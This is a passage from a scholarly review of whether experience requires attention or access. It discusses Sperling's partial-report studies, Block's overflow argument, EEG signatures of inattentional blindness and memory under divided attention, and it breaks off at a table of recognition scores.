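Cohen, Cavanagh and colleagues (2012), in *The attentional requirements of consciousness*, concluded that attention is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. They accepted that attention can work on things people do not experience, but rejected the supposed cases of experience without attention. If a harder task makes people blind to scenes, the people who recognised scenes during an easier task presumably had some attention to spare. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017) reached a similar conclusion about statistical summaries of groups of objects, which people also perceive less well when they divide their attention.

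In their reply, *Top-down attention and consciousness*, Tsuchiya, Block and Koch say they had claimed only that people can experience some things in the *near* absence of top-down attention. They concede that behavioural experiments cannot exclude a little diffuse attention. They also doubt that anyone can separate consciousness from the attention a stimulus attracts by itself, because a stronger stimulus attracts more attention. But they deny that finding one task that abolishes perception shows that perception always requires attention. A demanding task does more than withdraw attention, so it may disrupt perception in other ways.

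*Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) offers one such explanation. Two tasks done together amount to a single, more complex task, and people may do worse because they can handle only so much complexity in a decision. If so, a drop in accuracy would not show that they had failed to experience the scene. But the paper also concludes that every task seems to require some attention.

Tsuchiya, Block and Koch see no reason anyone would need top-down attention to experience a single bar on an empty screen, because they think attention resolves competition between objects and there is no competition here. But someone with only one thing to look at is probably attending to it, whether or not attention improves what she sees.

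They propose a more decisive experiment on animals. Researchers would use light to switch off the nerve connections that carry signals from higher brain regions back to the visual cortex. This would remove top-down attention, and they could then see whether the animal still responded sensibly to what was in front of it. But Koch and Tsuchiya imagined a similar experiment on a monkey in 2007, and predicted that the monkey would keep performing a well-practised task *without* consciousness. A sensible response would therefore not show that the animal had experienced anything.

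So far, nobody has produced a clear case of experience without any attention. But the evidence counts against the stronger claim that people need focused attention to experience anything. Li's participants had too little attention left to tell a T from an L, yet they could recognise animals, and people in similar experiments report seeing such things, if only dimly. Someone who thinks attention is necessary can still argue that experience requires only diffuse attention. To test that claim, researchers would need to measure diffuse attention without inferring it from the fact that the person saw something.

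## Cues after the display: is more experienced than can be reported?

People can fail to report much of a display even when they are attending to all of it. If a dozen letters appear for a twentieth of a second, most people can name about four, but they insist that they saw more and forgot the rest before they could report it. Asking them to list what they saw cannot test this, because they can't list letters they have forgotten. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), the psychologist George Sperling instead asked people to report only part of the display, and did not tell them which part until the letters had gone.

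### Sperling's letters

Sperling tested five people, each over 12 sessions. His fullest cards showed three rows of four symbols, a mixture of consonants and digits, for 50 milliseconds. When the observers tried to write down everything, they got 4.3 of the 12 symbols right on average. They got about as many right with six or eight letters, however he arranged them. Showing six letters for half a second instead of 15 milliseconds made no systematic difference, so the short exposure did not cause the limit.

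In the other condition, a tone sounded just after the card went dark. A high tone meant that the observer should report the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. Sperling compares this to a school examination. A few questions can show roughly how much a student knows, provided she doesn't learn the questions in advance. Since the observers could not predict the tone, their score on one row was a fair sample of what they could have reported from any row:

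letters available = average number correct in the cued row × number of rows

The observers correctly reported about 3.03 of the four symbols in the cued row. Across three rows, that gives an estimate of 9.1 of the 12 symbols, more than twice as many as they reported when they tried to report everything. Individual estimates ranged from 8.1 to 11.0, and lucky guesses could have added at most about 0.4. When the tone came a second late, the observers got only 38% of the row right, which gives an estimate of 4.6 symbols, hardly better than a full report. Sperling concluded that the extra symbols came from a rapidly fading visual image. A bright field shown straight after the letters roughly halved the scores. Most viewers said the letters still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after they had gone.

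Nobody could name nine symbols at once, but the observers could name most of whichever four the tone selected. Some kinds of selection worked much better than others. On cards with two rows of four symbols, Sperling also used tones that meant "only the letters" or "only the numbers", and the estimate was then only 0.2 above the full report. This is probably because people can find the top row without recognising anything in it, but have to recognise a symbol to know that it is a number. If so, much of the surplus consisted of shapes that the observers had not yet identified.

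### A larger store that lasts for seconds

Sperling's image faded within a second. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, found that cues could help for longer. People saw a set of rectangles, then a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, then the rectangles again, and had to say whether one had changed its orientation. A cue pointing to the location of the rectangle that might change helped at any time during the grey screen, but not afterwards. Landman and colleagues inferred that people hold a large representation of the first display until the second one overwrites it. Cueing a wrong rectangle before the right one did no harm, so selecting one item left the others available.

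Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, measured this store with displays of up to 32 rectangles. They estimated its capacity, K, with a standard formula:

K = N × (H + R − 1)

Suppose someone remembers K of the N rectangles. She answers correctly when the cue points to one of those and guesses otherwise. H is the proportion of changes she detects, and R is the proportion of unchanged rectangles she correctly calls unchanged. If she tends to guess "changed", H rises and R falls by the same amount, so H + R equals 1 + K/N however she guesses. With eight rectangles and 75% correct on both kinds of trial, K is 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 4.

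Capacity was about four when the cue came after the second display, but above ten when it came on the blank screen one second after the first display disappeared. A cue after only ten milliseconds produced nearly perfect scores even with 32 white rectangles on black, but this depended on an afterimage, and a flash of light removed the afterimage's contribution. The same flash did not affect the benefit of the one-second cue, but a display of irrelevant rectangles in the same places eliminated it. Sligte and colleagues therefore distinguish a "fragile" memory, which lasts at least four seconds, from both iconic and working memory.

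People might have exceeded the limit of four by remembering several rectangles as one pattern. To prevent this, Sligte and colleagues rotated all the other rectangles between the displays, so anyone relying on the pattern would have seen a change on every trial. The rotation also made the late cue less effective and inflated the difference between the cues by about 20%, but the rest of the difference remained. Fragile memory still held about twice as much when the items were letters and digits or signs of the zodiac, which are hard to combine into a pattern.

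Other researchers doubt that there is a separate store. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* describes a widespread assumption that such cues act within working memory. A cue might, for instance, protect one item there from interference by the second display. With or without a separate store, people kept information about more than four items until the second display arrived. But if all of it was already in working memory, they may have had access to all of it, and the experiment would not be evidence of experience beyond access.

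Some researchers also thought that fragile memory does not depend on attention. In *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, Lopez and Montemayor (2025) cite a study by Chiarella and colleagues (2023) as evidence that attention modulates fragile memory, and use this to support their view that all experience requires some form of attention. The evidence supports that view only weakly, because attention could increase what fragile memory holds without being necessary for it to hold anything.

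### The overflow argument

Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh*, uses these experiments to argue that experience "overflows" access. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Until the cue arrives, observers have specific information about all or nearly all the items.
2. They experience the items in that detail, including the ones that no cue ever selects. *(The data do not establish this premise.)*
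3. They can have access to only about four items at once, because access depends on working memory.
4. Therefore they experience more than they have access to.

The scores show what information survived until the cue, but not whether anyone experienced it. For that, Block relies on observers' reports that they saw all or almost all of the letters. He notes that psychologists who try the experiment on themselves still say this after finding that they can name only three or four. Ward (2018), in *Downgraded phenomenology*, points out that Sperling never measured these impressions directly. It is also unclear whether his observers had them from the start or only after many sessions of practice.

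Block does not claim that any letter is inaccessible. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), he compares the letters that no tone selects to losing lottery tickets. Most tickets must lose, but any of them could have won. Likewise, the observer could have reported any of these letters if the tone had been different.

The theory of neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache includes a category for such letters. They hold that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a "workspace" that many brain systems share. Some information can never enter. Other information is in contact with the workspace and would enter if the person attended to it, and a small part of that is inside at any moment. As Phillips explains, Block thinks people can experience information that is merely in contact with the workspace, whereas Dehaene and his colleagues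 call it preconscious.

Some philosophers accept that experience is rich but deny that it goes beyond access. Peter Carruthers argues that while a display is in view, the senses can keep far more information available across the brain than working memory can hold on its own. Gross and Flombaum (2017), in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?*, reject the common picture of a series of memory stores with declining capacity. They favour the view that working memory is a flexible resource with no fixed limit, which people can spread thinly over many items. An observer might then have some access to all twelve letters, but with too little precision to name most of them.

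### Unconscious until the cue

Michael Cohen and the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2011) suggest that the identities of the letters remain unconscious until the cue directs attention to them. On their account, someone who hears the high tone becomes conscious of the letters in the top row but never of the specific letters in the other rows. This account predicts Sperling's scores as well as Block's does.

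Block objects that there is no independent evidence of such detailed unconscious iconic memory, and that the proposal contradicts what observers say. Earlier experiments with masked discs and hidden words show that people can process a colour or a word without seeing it, but not that they can hold a dozen letters unconsciously for several hundred milliseconds. Block is right that his opponents have to assume something unproven, but his own assumption that people experience all the letters in detail is also unproven.

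Phillips suggests that in the experiments with rectangles, the cued item may never become conscious. Its unconscious trace could make the rectangle in the second display look familiar or unfamiliar, and people would answer accordingly. However, when researchers used pictures of familiar objects, people who had detected a change could often pick out the earlier picture from four options. Phillips replies that the right picture might also have felt more familiar. Familiarity does not easily explain how Sperling's observers performed, because they had to write down the letters without seeing them again.

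Vandenbroucke and colleagues, who work with Lamme, asked people how sure they were of their answers about the rectangles. Capacity was around ten items for fragile memory and just under six for working memory, yet people judged their own accuracy about equally well in both conditions. The researchers concluded that fragile memory is not unconscious. But Phillips points out that people rated their confidence only about items that a cue had already selected, so the ratings provide little evidence about the rest.

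### Letters in general, or pieces of letters

A less drastic alternative is that observers experience the whole display, but not in detail. They might see a grid of letters without seeing which letters they are, just as a line of print in the corner of the eye looks like print even when no word is legible. Or they might see scattered strokes and curves. In either case they would have experienced the whole display, which would explain why they say they saw all the letters.

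Sid Kouider and colleagues looked for evidence of this by putting a rotated or mirror-reversed letter among the normal ones. When the altered letter was in a row the tone had not selected, people sometimes reported seeing a normal version of it. This suggests they had seen only parts of the letter and filled in the rest.

Block answers that the experiment had largely destroyed the image it was meant to examine. The letters had low contrast and a mask followed them, so people recalled only 1.47 of the four letters in a cued row. Across three rows, that is 4.41 of 12 letters, about the capacity of working memory. He adds that the illusion accounted for errors in only about 10% to 15% of cases. He accepts that experience may be fragmentary if the fragments are enough to tell letters apart, but he finds the idea of a general "letter" with no particular shape harder to understand. Blurred print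 is a fair example of what his opponents mean, although print in the corner of the eye is always there, and Sperling's observers could read whichever row the tone selected.

Bronfman and colleagues ran another test using colour. They showed people rows of coloured letters and cued one row for recall. People could also judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, apparently without recalling fewer letters. Bronfman and colleagues concluded that people must have experienced the individual colours. When Ward, Bear and Scholl (2016) repeated the experiment with more precise questions, most people said they had seen colour only in a general sense. People who said they had clearly seen the colours of individual letters judged the variety no more accurately than those who reported only a vague sense of colour.

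Ward and her colleagues also shuffled the colours in the uncued rows partway through half of the trials, which changed the colours of 18 letters but kept the overall variety the same. None of the 12 people in either of their two experiments noticed. They missed 3,456 changes in letter colours over 192 such trials. Phillips denies that this counts against Bronfman, who had already suggested that the individual colours never reach lasting memory. If they don't, people can't report them or compare them with the new ones, even if they experienced both.

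### Experience that the cue helps to create

The remaining possibility is that the brain determines what people experience only after the cue arrives. It would then seem to an observer that she saw the top row clearly during the flash, but only because the high tone came soon enough to influence her experience. If a low tone had followed the same flash, she would have experienced it differently.

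Sergent and colleagues (2013) tested whether a cue can change how people experience a stimulus that has already disappeared. They showed people a faint target and drew attention to its location up to 400 milliseconds after it had gone. The late cue helped people judge the target more accurately and led them to rate it as more visible. It mainly reduced the number of trials in which people said they had seen nothing. Sergent and colleagues argue that if the cue had only strengthened the memory of something already experienced, it should have raised low ratings but not ratings of zero. They conclude that attention after the event can trigger an experience that would not otherwise have occurred. If so, experience can begin hundreds of milliseconds after the stimulus has ended, and a cue in Sperling's experiment could change what people experienced as well as what they remembered.

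Phillips had proposed this kind of reading of Sperling, but he does not think Sergent's result confirms it. A faint experience may be lost completely unless something helps to store it, and someone who has lost it will say she saw nothing. In that case, a late cue would raise some ratings above zero by helping to store experiences that had already occurred. The result does show that a report of having seen nothing can depend on events after the stimulus has gone. It leaves open whether those events affect the experience or only the memory of it, which is the same question that inattentional amnesia raised about the gorilla.

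### Ward's case against rich experience

Ward argues from what people miss. Some people in her experiments with Scholl failed to report a new object even while it was in plain view. Anyone who says they experienced the object has to accept that they couldn't use the experience, even to pick the object out of a line-up afterwards. Likewise, if people experienced the 18 letters changing colour, it made no difference to anything they did. Ward concludes that supporters of overflow can accommodate these failures only by "downgrading" experience until it has no function or no longer resembles the vivid world that people take themselves to see. That would be awkward for Block, who relies on this impression of richness.

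Ward gives the example of a driver who hits a child in the road. It seems natural to say that the driver did not see the child. A supporter of rich experience might have to say that he saw her in full detail but failed to store or compare what he saw. Ward does not think rich experience is worth defending if this is what it means.

Her argument is strongest against the claim that people experience everything in front of them in detail, whether they attend to it or not. Sperling's observers were attending to the whole card, and they could have used the information about the uncued letters, because a different tone would have let them report those letters. Someone could therefore accept that people are blind to many unattended objects and still hold that they experience twelve letters when they look for letters. The missed colours are a harder case for Block, since they belonged to the same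 letters. But Ward concedes that people may have seen all the colours and failed to store them, so her experiment does not rule out rich experience. She also assumes that experience should be useful, which Block's side disputes.

### Can anyone confirm an experience beyond access?

Lopez and Montemayor cite Amir and colleagues (2023) as a good recent example of research suggesting that people can have experiences they lack access to. But people can describe an experience only once they have access to it, so their answers don't establish whether they had the experience earlier or only had information that they later used to form a judgement.

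Cohen and Dennett conclude from this that the hypothesis of consciousness without access is unscientific and "doomed", since no observation could confirm or refute it. Phillips thinks their argument supports a weaker conclusion at most. Cohen and Dennett allow that emotional reactions could be evidence of an experience, but such reactions are not access in the relevant sense. So their objection applies only to experience that has no effects of any kind, and Block's uncued letters are not like that. Phillips adds that the opposite hypothesis, that experience *requires* access, is equally hard to confirm. If nobody can test for experience without access, a failure to find any is not evidence against it.

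Block argues that scientists should look for the theory that best explains all the evidence, of which reports are only a part. He compares the problem to estimating the error in measurements of the moon's diameter. Astronomers can check those measurements only by making more, which contain errors of their own. But they can model the errors in each technique, and any real changes in the moon, and see which models best predict the results. Similarly, if a theory that treats experience and access as separate explained behaviour and brain processes better, researchers would have a reason to believe in experiences that nobody reported. Block admits that the comparison is imperfect, because many people think access is part of what makes a state an experience, while nobody seriously thinks measuring the moon is part of what gives it a diameter. He also accepts that the method may fail because nobody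 can explain why any brain process should be accompanied by experience.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has turned Block's idea into a procedure. Researchers would start from cases that everyone accepts as conscious and look for features of brain activity and behaviour that tend to occur together. If these features formed two clusters, Shea would take one to indicate experience and the other access. Phillips objects that Dehaene's side also expects two clusters, one for preconscious information and one for information that people both experience and have access to, so finding two would not show which description is right.

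In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within a decade whether consciousness requires access. Six years later, Phillips concluded that they did not know how to settle it. He recommended humility rather than taking a side, but he did not claim that science cannot answer the question, because nobody has shown that it cannot.

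## Brain recordings: separating experience from report

Block hopes that brain recordings will help show whether people have experiences they never report. Researchers make the recordings while the object is in view, so the recordings do not depend on memory. But researchers still have to work out which brain activity goes with experience, either from a theory or by comparing people who noticed the object with people who didn't.

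### Two theories of a missed object

*Global neuronal workspace theory*, which Dehaene and Naccache defend, holds that many specialised circuits in the brain process information unconsciously and in parallel. Neurons with long-range connections link these circuits, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain and the parietal cortex further back. In this theory, information becomes conscious when this network amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, an abrupt change that proponents call ignition. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which Dehaene co-authored, places ignition about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears.

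In 2006 Dehaene and colleagues distinguished subliminal, preconscious and conscious processing. On their account, processing is subliminal if the stimulus is too weak to ignite the workspace even when the person attends to it, as with a word hidden by a mask. It is preconscious if the stimulus is strong enough but the person is attending to something else, as with the unnoticed gorilla, so the activity stays mostly in sensory areas. It is conscious if a strong stimulus receives attention and ignites the workspace.

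According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, by contrast, feedback within sensory areas is enough for experience, even without attention. When someone sees an image, signals first travel forward through the visual cortex, from early areas that respond to edges to later areas that respond to whole objects. The later areas then send signals back. Mudrik and colleagues point out that, under this theory, someone can have an experience that she firmly denies having. She would have experienced the gorilla if it set off enough feedback in her visual cortex.

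The two theories may therefore agree about what happens in the viewer's brain. Melloni and colleagues say workspace theorists also expect unseen objects to produce local feedback during the first 250 milliseconds. Lamme would take such feedback as a sign of experience without access, while Dehaene would call it preconscious processing, so finding it would not show which of them is right.

### Ignored words in the scanner

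Geraint Rees and colleagues (1999) used brain imaging to test whether people fail to see words they ignore (inattentional blindness) or see them and then forget them (inattentional amnesia). Participants watched a rapid stream of drawings with letter strings printed over them, and looked for repetitions among either the drawings or the letters. Some of the strings were words and others were meaningless. When participants attended to the letters, words produced more activity than meaningless strings in several brain areas. When they attended to the drawings, the scans showed no such difference, although they were looking straight at the letters. If they had read the words and then forgotten them, the words should still have produced more activity at the time. Rees and colleagues concluded that people are blind to words they ignore.

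Failing to find a difference counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts one and the method could have detected it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, the method Rees used, measures changes in blood flow that take seconds, so it can miss a brief or weak response. *Inattentional Amnesia to Words in a High Attentional Load Task* repeated the task with electrical recordings, which track brain activity by the millisecond, and found different responses to ignored words and ignored nonwords. This undermines the claim that the brain had stopped processing the words, but it doesn't establish the amnesia that the title suggests. Hidden words can slow people down even when people don't see them, so a brain may distinguish words from nonsense without any experience of reading.

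The comparison also tests whether participants read the words, not whether they saw the letters. Participants could have experienced every string as a jumble of letters without recognising any words. Words and nonsense would then have produced the same activity, and subtracting one from the other would have removed any activity related to that experience.

### Squares that people missed 240 times

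Scalp electrodes pick up so much unrelated activity that researchers usually have to average responses to a hundred or more presentations of a stimulus. But inattentional blindness experiments usually allow only one critical trial per person. In *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012) got around this by using a visual pattern that many people could miss hundreds of times.

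Their participants saw a grid of 400 short white lines inside a ring of eight red discs. Every second or so, the lines changed direction for 300 milliseconds. On half of these occasions the new arrangement was random. On 40% of them, some of the lines formed a square, and on the remaining 10% a diamond. The experiment had three phases with identical displays:

1. Participants watched for a disc that became slightly dimmer. The square appeared 240 times, and afterwards the researchers asked whether participants had seen any patterns in the lines.
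2. Participants did the same task again, but the questions had alerted them to the patterns.
3. Participants ignored the discs and watched for diamonds, so they now had to attend to the shapes.

Comparing the first two phases shows what changes when people notice the square while it is still irrelevant to their task. Comparing the second and third shows what changes when a shape they already notice becomes relevant.

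Twenty of the 38 participants missed the squares in the first phase. Besides asking a yes-or-no question, the researchers showed everyone six patterns and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that each had appeared. The 16 non-noticers with usable recordings gave the square an average of 1.8, less than the 2.8 they gave an X that had never appeared. So caution does not explain why they failed to report the square, although a small group could still have had some faint knowledge of it.

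The electrical response to squares differed from the response to random lines at 220–260 milliseconds whether or not participants noticed the squares, by 0.64 microvolts in non-noticers and 0.54 in noticers. A second difference, at 300–340 milliseconds, appeared only in people who noticed the squares. It was 0.69 microvolts in noticers and 0.03 in non-noticers, but rose to 0.43 in non-noticers once they saw the squares in the second phase. Several later signals appeared only in the third phase, when the shapes mattered to the task.

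Pitts and colleagues suggest that the first signal reflects the brain joining lines into contours, and that the second reflects awareness. They compare the second signal to Block's phenomenal consciousness and the later ones to access consciousness. But in the second phase people could report the squares, and some volunteered that they now couldn't stop seeing them, so they had access to the squares in Block's sense even though they didn't need them for the task. The design therefore separates noticing the squares from using them in a task.

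The first signal may also be a problem for recurrent processing theory. It comes late enough to depend on feedback from higher visual areas, and if it does, people can have such feedback without being aware of the pattern. Pitts and colleagues note that the main task may instead have delayed the forward sweep. Lamme can also reply that his theory allows the non-noticers to have experienced the squares without being able to say so, in which case the first signal would be a sign of that experience.

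### Faces, and the wave that follows the task

*Neural Signatures of Conscious Face Perception in an Inattentional Blindness Paradigm* (Shafto and Pitts, 2015) used the same three phases with a face drawn in short lines. It appeared in the centre of the screen behind twelve moving green dots, and participants watched for a dot to brighten. Fifteen of the 30 people in the analysis missed the face throughout the first phase. In the third phase, everyone looked for faces with a missing eye, nose or mouth.

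Three signals were of particular interest. The N170 is a negative wave that faces reliably produce. The visual awareness negativity follows it at the back of the head and resembles the signal that accompanied noticing in the experiment with squares. The P3b is a later positive wave that workspace theorists had taken as a sign of ignition. The table gives the difference, in microvolts, between responses to faces and to random lines for the people who missed the face at first.

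| Signal | Not noticed | Noticed, irrelevant | Noticed, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| N170 (180–220 ms) | −0.19 | −0.88 | −2.57 |
| Visual awareness negativity (265–305 ms) | −0.20 | −0.94 | −3.18 |
| P3b (400–600 ms) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 2.78 |

The two early signals were significant only once people noticed the face, while the P3b became significant only once the face was relevant. Among those who had noticed from the start, the P3b was 0.57 microvolts in the second phase, about a fifth of its size in the same people when the faces were relevant. That fell short of the study's strict significance threshold but would have passed a conventional one, so noticing alone may produce a weak P3b.

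The P3b behaves similarly for touch. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity* cites an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which the P3b accompanied conscious touch when people had to detect it, but not in a matching task where the absence of a touch mattered as much as its presence. These results count strongly against the P3b as a general sign of experience. They are weaker evidence against the workspace theory itself, because its defenders can say that ignition occurs without producing this wave.

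Shafto and Pitts are more cautious about the early signals. They had expected the N170 even in people who missed the face, because other researchers had recorded it for unseen faces. But participants in those earlier studies had been attending to the place where the faces appeared. Shafto and Pitts therefore think the N170 depends on attention to faces and is not itself a sign of awareness. The visual awareness negativity might also reflect attention. They suggest that the three phases could equally be called inattention, partial attention and full attention, which would explain why both early signals grew when the face became relevant.

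### Asking half a second later

In both experiments, participants answered questions at the end of a phase lasting ten minutes or more, and those who noticed the pattern had not necessarily seen it every time. Only seven of the 32 participants in the squares experiment thought they had seen the square more than 100 times. The averages for "noticed" squares therefore include many that participants did not see.

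*Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a conference abstract by Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026), describes a way to ask about individual stimuli. Participants played a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. In a third of the trials, the game paused half a second after a picture appeared, just as the picture vanished, and players said whether they had seen it. Melloni and colleagues had already published a detailed design for such a game, in which players steer a coloured ball to catch falling discs. When the game pauses, an arrow points to where the picture was, so that players are less likely to forget it. Sometimes the arrow points to a place where nothing appeared, which identifies players who say "yes" too readily.

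When players reported seeing the picture, a visual awareness negativity appeared at about 220–270 milliseconds. A second stage followed at about 320–550 milliseconds, with a negative signal towards the front of the head and a positive one at the back. The P3b appeared only at about 800–1,000 milliseconds, 300–500 milliseconds after the request for a report. Sergent's experiments showed that a late cue can change what people say they saw, but it could not have caused signals that began before the cue.

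The remaining two thirds of the trials had no question. The researchers used the trials with reports to train a computer program to tell "seen" from "unseen" by brain activity, then used it to label the others. The trials it labelled as seen had both early stages but no P3b. Finding the early stages is weak evidence, because a program that picks out trials resembling the reported ones will tend to find the same signals again. The missing P3b is more informative, and fits the earlier finding that this wave depends on the task.

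Pitts and his co-authors suggest that the second stage may be necessary for awareness. But the players never knew whether a question was coming, so they had reason to keep each picture in mind even when no question followed, and the second stage might reflect that effort. In the second phase of the squares experiment, people had no task involving the pattern, and no comparable activity followed the signal that accompanied noticing.

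### Seeing lines or seeing a face

*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* (Hense, Peters and colleagues, 2026) compared people who saw nothing, people who saw lines and people who saw a face in the same lines. While participants counted rectangles crossing the screen, 32 bright lines forming an abstract face appeared in the background for 300 milliseconds at a time. One group knew nothing about the lines, another knew to expect lines, and a third knew that they formed a face. The researchers excluded people whose later reports did not match their group, and some with poor data or too few sightings. This left 32 people who had seen nothing, 23 who had seen lines and 30 who had seen a face.

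People who saw only the lines showed a negative signal at the back of the head from 190 to 315 milliseconds. People who saw a face showed a longer and more widespread negative signal, including activity on the right side that the first group did not show. Only people who saw the face showed later positive signals, between 350 and 600 milliseconds, and these did not have the usual form of a P3b. The negative signal, called the visual awareness negativity, therefore seems to depend on what people see, not just on whether they see something.

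In inattentional agnosia, viewers would see the gorilla only as a smudge, so they might show the early signal without the later activity that goes with recognition. The non-noticers in this experiment lacked the early signal too, which suggests that they did not see the lines as clearly as the second group did.

However, the groups differed in more than experience. Telling people about a face gives them expectations and makes the lines meaningful. Those who saw the face also made larger counting errors than those who saw nothing (13% on average, compared with 9%), which suggests that they gave the face some of their attention. Hense and colleagues found no sign that counting performance explained the differences in brain activity, but they accept that they cannot rule out effects of attention or the social importance of faces.

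### The Cogitate test of rival theories

The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory, along with researchers committed to neither. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters locate the relevant network mainly towards the back of the brain. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results of testing predictions that both sides had agreed in advance.

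The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They watched for particular targets. When the targets were one letter and one invented letter, for example, all faces and objects were irrelevant to the task. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors, and electrodes inside the skulls of patients with epilepsy. They then tested whether a computer program could use the activity in different brain areas to identify what a person was looking at.

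Activity in the prefrontal cortex differed between faces and objects even when both were irrelevant to the task, so the region's involvement is not simply a result of giving a report. But its activity did not show which individual face or object people saw. Magnetic recordings showed only a weak signal there for the direction a face was turned, and that signal may have leaked from areas further back. Activity at the back of the brain showed the direction clearly. If people experienced which way the faces were turned, the workspace theory implies that this information should have reached the prefrontal cortex too. Defenders of the theory can answer that neurons there may represent such details in a way these methods cannot detect.

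Workspace theorists had also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Many electrodes recorded the first burst, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both. The results also did not support integrated information theory's prediction that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed.

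We can learn little about a missed gorilla from these results, because participants attended to every picture and could have reported it. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as recurrent processing theorists might also expect, but the experiment cannot show whether such activity would be enough for experience if the rest of the brain did not respond to it. Mudrik and colleagues review other experiments that reduced or removed the need to report. These generally found much less prefrontal activity, but activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, such as its lower side region, still tended to change with what people saw. This is a problem both for the view that sensory areas are enough for experience and for the view that experience requires activity across the whole brain.

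### Experience, access or encoding?

The P3b mainly tracks the use of information in a task or report. The visual awareness negativity is a better candidate for a sign of experience, because it appears when people notice something irrelevant to their task and is small or absent when they don't. But people who say they noticed a square have experienced it, had access to it and remembered it until someone asked. In people who deny noticing it, at least one of these did not happen, and the recordings do not show which.

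If the signal reflected only the formation of a lasting memory, we would not expect to find it in the video game, where players had to remember a picture for only a moment. But it could still reflect the encoding of information into working memory. Supporters of the amnesia explanation could then say that non-noticers experienced the square but did not encode it, which is why the signal was missing. In 2012, Pitts and his colleagues were unwilling to equate the signal with awareness. They thought it might instead reflect the binding of simple features into an object, which could be necessary but not sufficient for awareness.

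Researchers therefore still depend on later reports even when they record at the right moment, because they use those reports to decide which recordings to compare. Shafto and Pitts counted people as blind to the face if they did not describe it and said they were "uncertain" whether it had appeared. Nartker's experiments suggest that this group could include some people with faint impressions. If some of them experienced the face and forgot it, their recordings would still go into the "unaware" average, and any signal of experience that both groups shared would disappear when one average was subtracted from the other. The program in the video-game study has the same limitation, since it was trained to identify "seen" from the players' answers.

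Shea's procedure starts from cases that everyone accepts as conscious. It would help only if an unreported experience produced the same signal as a reported one. Dehaene and Lamme disagree about whether it does, because Lamme thinks feedback in the visual cortex is enough for experience, while Dehaene thinks experience also requires ignition.

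## Memory tests: does attention determine what is remembered?

Researchers sort brain recordings by what people later report, so they need to know why people remember some things and not others. If people remember only what they attend to, someone may not remember the gorilla because she didn't attend to it, and her lack of memory would be poor evidence about what she experienced.

The claim that attention determines memory can mean three things. Attention may be necessary, so that nothing leaves a lasting memory unless people attend to it. It may be sufficient, so that people remember whatever they attend to. Or it may only make remembering more likely, without being necessary or sufficient. One clear counterexample would refute either of the first two claims, but such cases are hard to establish. It is difficult to show that someone who remembers something paid no attention to it at all,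 and a person who fails one memory test may pass a more sensitive one.

### Overlapping shapes

Irvin Rock and Daniel Gutman (1981) showed people pairs of overlapping outlines, one red and one green, like the pair in Macmillan's *Overlapping forms used in an experiment on attention*. Participants attended to one colour and judged how attractive its shapes were. In an unexpected test afterwards, they recognised the shapes they had judged but not the ones they had ignored. Rock and Gutman argued that people need attention to work out how the parts of a shape fit together. If so, participants couldn't remember the ignored shapes because they had never perceived them as shapes.

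Repetition can partly make up for a lack of attention. In *Regression to Egocentrically Determined Description of Form Under Conditions of Inattention*, Rock and Nijhawan (1989) had participants look at the centre of a display, where an abstract figure appeared for half a second between two clusters of dots. Twenty people judged whether the clusters contained the same number of dots, and saw each of 12 figures three times. In a later recognition test, they said "yes" to 60.8% of the figures that reappeared the same way up and 18.3% of new ones. Another 16 people ignored the dots and saw each figure once. They said "yes" to 66.7% of the old figures and 9.4% of the new. In pilot tests, people judging the dots recognised the figures only at chance if they had seen them fewer than three times.

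The dot task may not have removed attention completely. The figure lay between the two clusters, so anyone comparing them had to spread their attention across it. The researchers interviewed a similar group of 20 people, and 19 had not realised that any display had been repeated. Most felt they had guessed in the test. Rock and Nijhawan infer that these people had not attended to the figures. But the figures looked much alike, so someone could glance at one without realising she had seen it before.

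### Learning words while doing something else

Another way to study attention is to reduce it by degrees. Fergus Craik and colleagues, in *The effects of divided attention on encoding and retrieval processes* (1996), had people listen to words and later recall or recognise them. During either the learning or the test, people also had to react by hand to a series of visual signals. They remembered far less if they did this second task while learning, but about as much as usual if they did it during the test, although their reactions slowed more then than during learning. Asking people to concentrate more on the words improved their memory only if they did so while learning.

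Guez and Naveh-Benjamin (2013), in *The Asymmetrical Effects of Divided Attention on Encoding and Retrieval Processes*, suspected that this comparison was unfair. Experimenters test people's memory of what they learned while distracted, but not their memory of a test they took while distracted. So the researchers gave 22 students a second test on the new words that had served as wrong answers in the first. The distracting task was to respond to high, medium and low tones. The scores in the table are the proportion of old words recognised minus the proportion of new words wrongly called old.

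| Attention | Words from the list (first test) | New words from the first test (second test) |
|---|---|---|
| Full throughout | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Divided while learning the list | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Divided during the first test | 0.63 | 0.47 |

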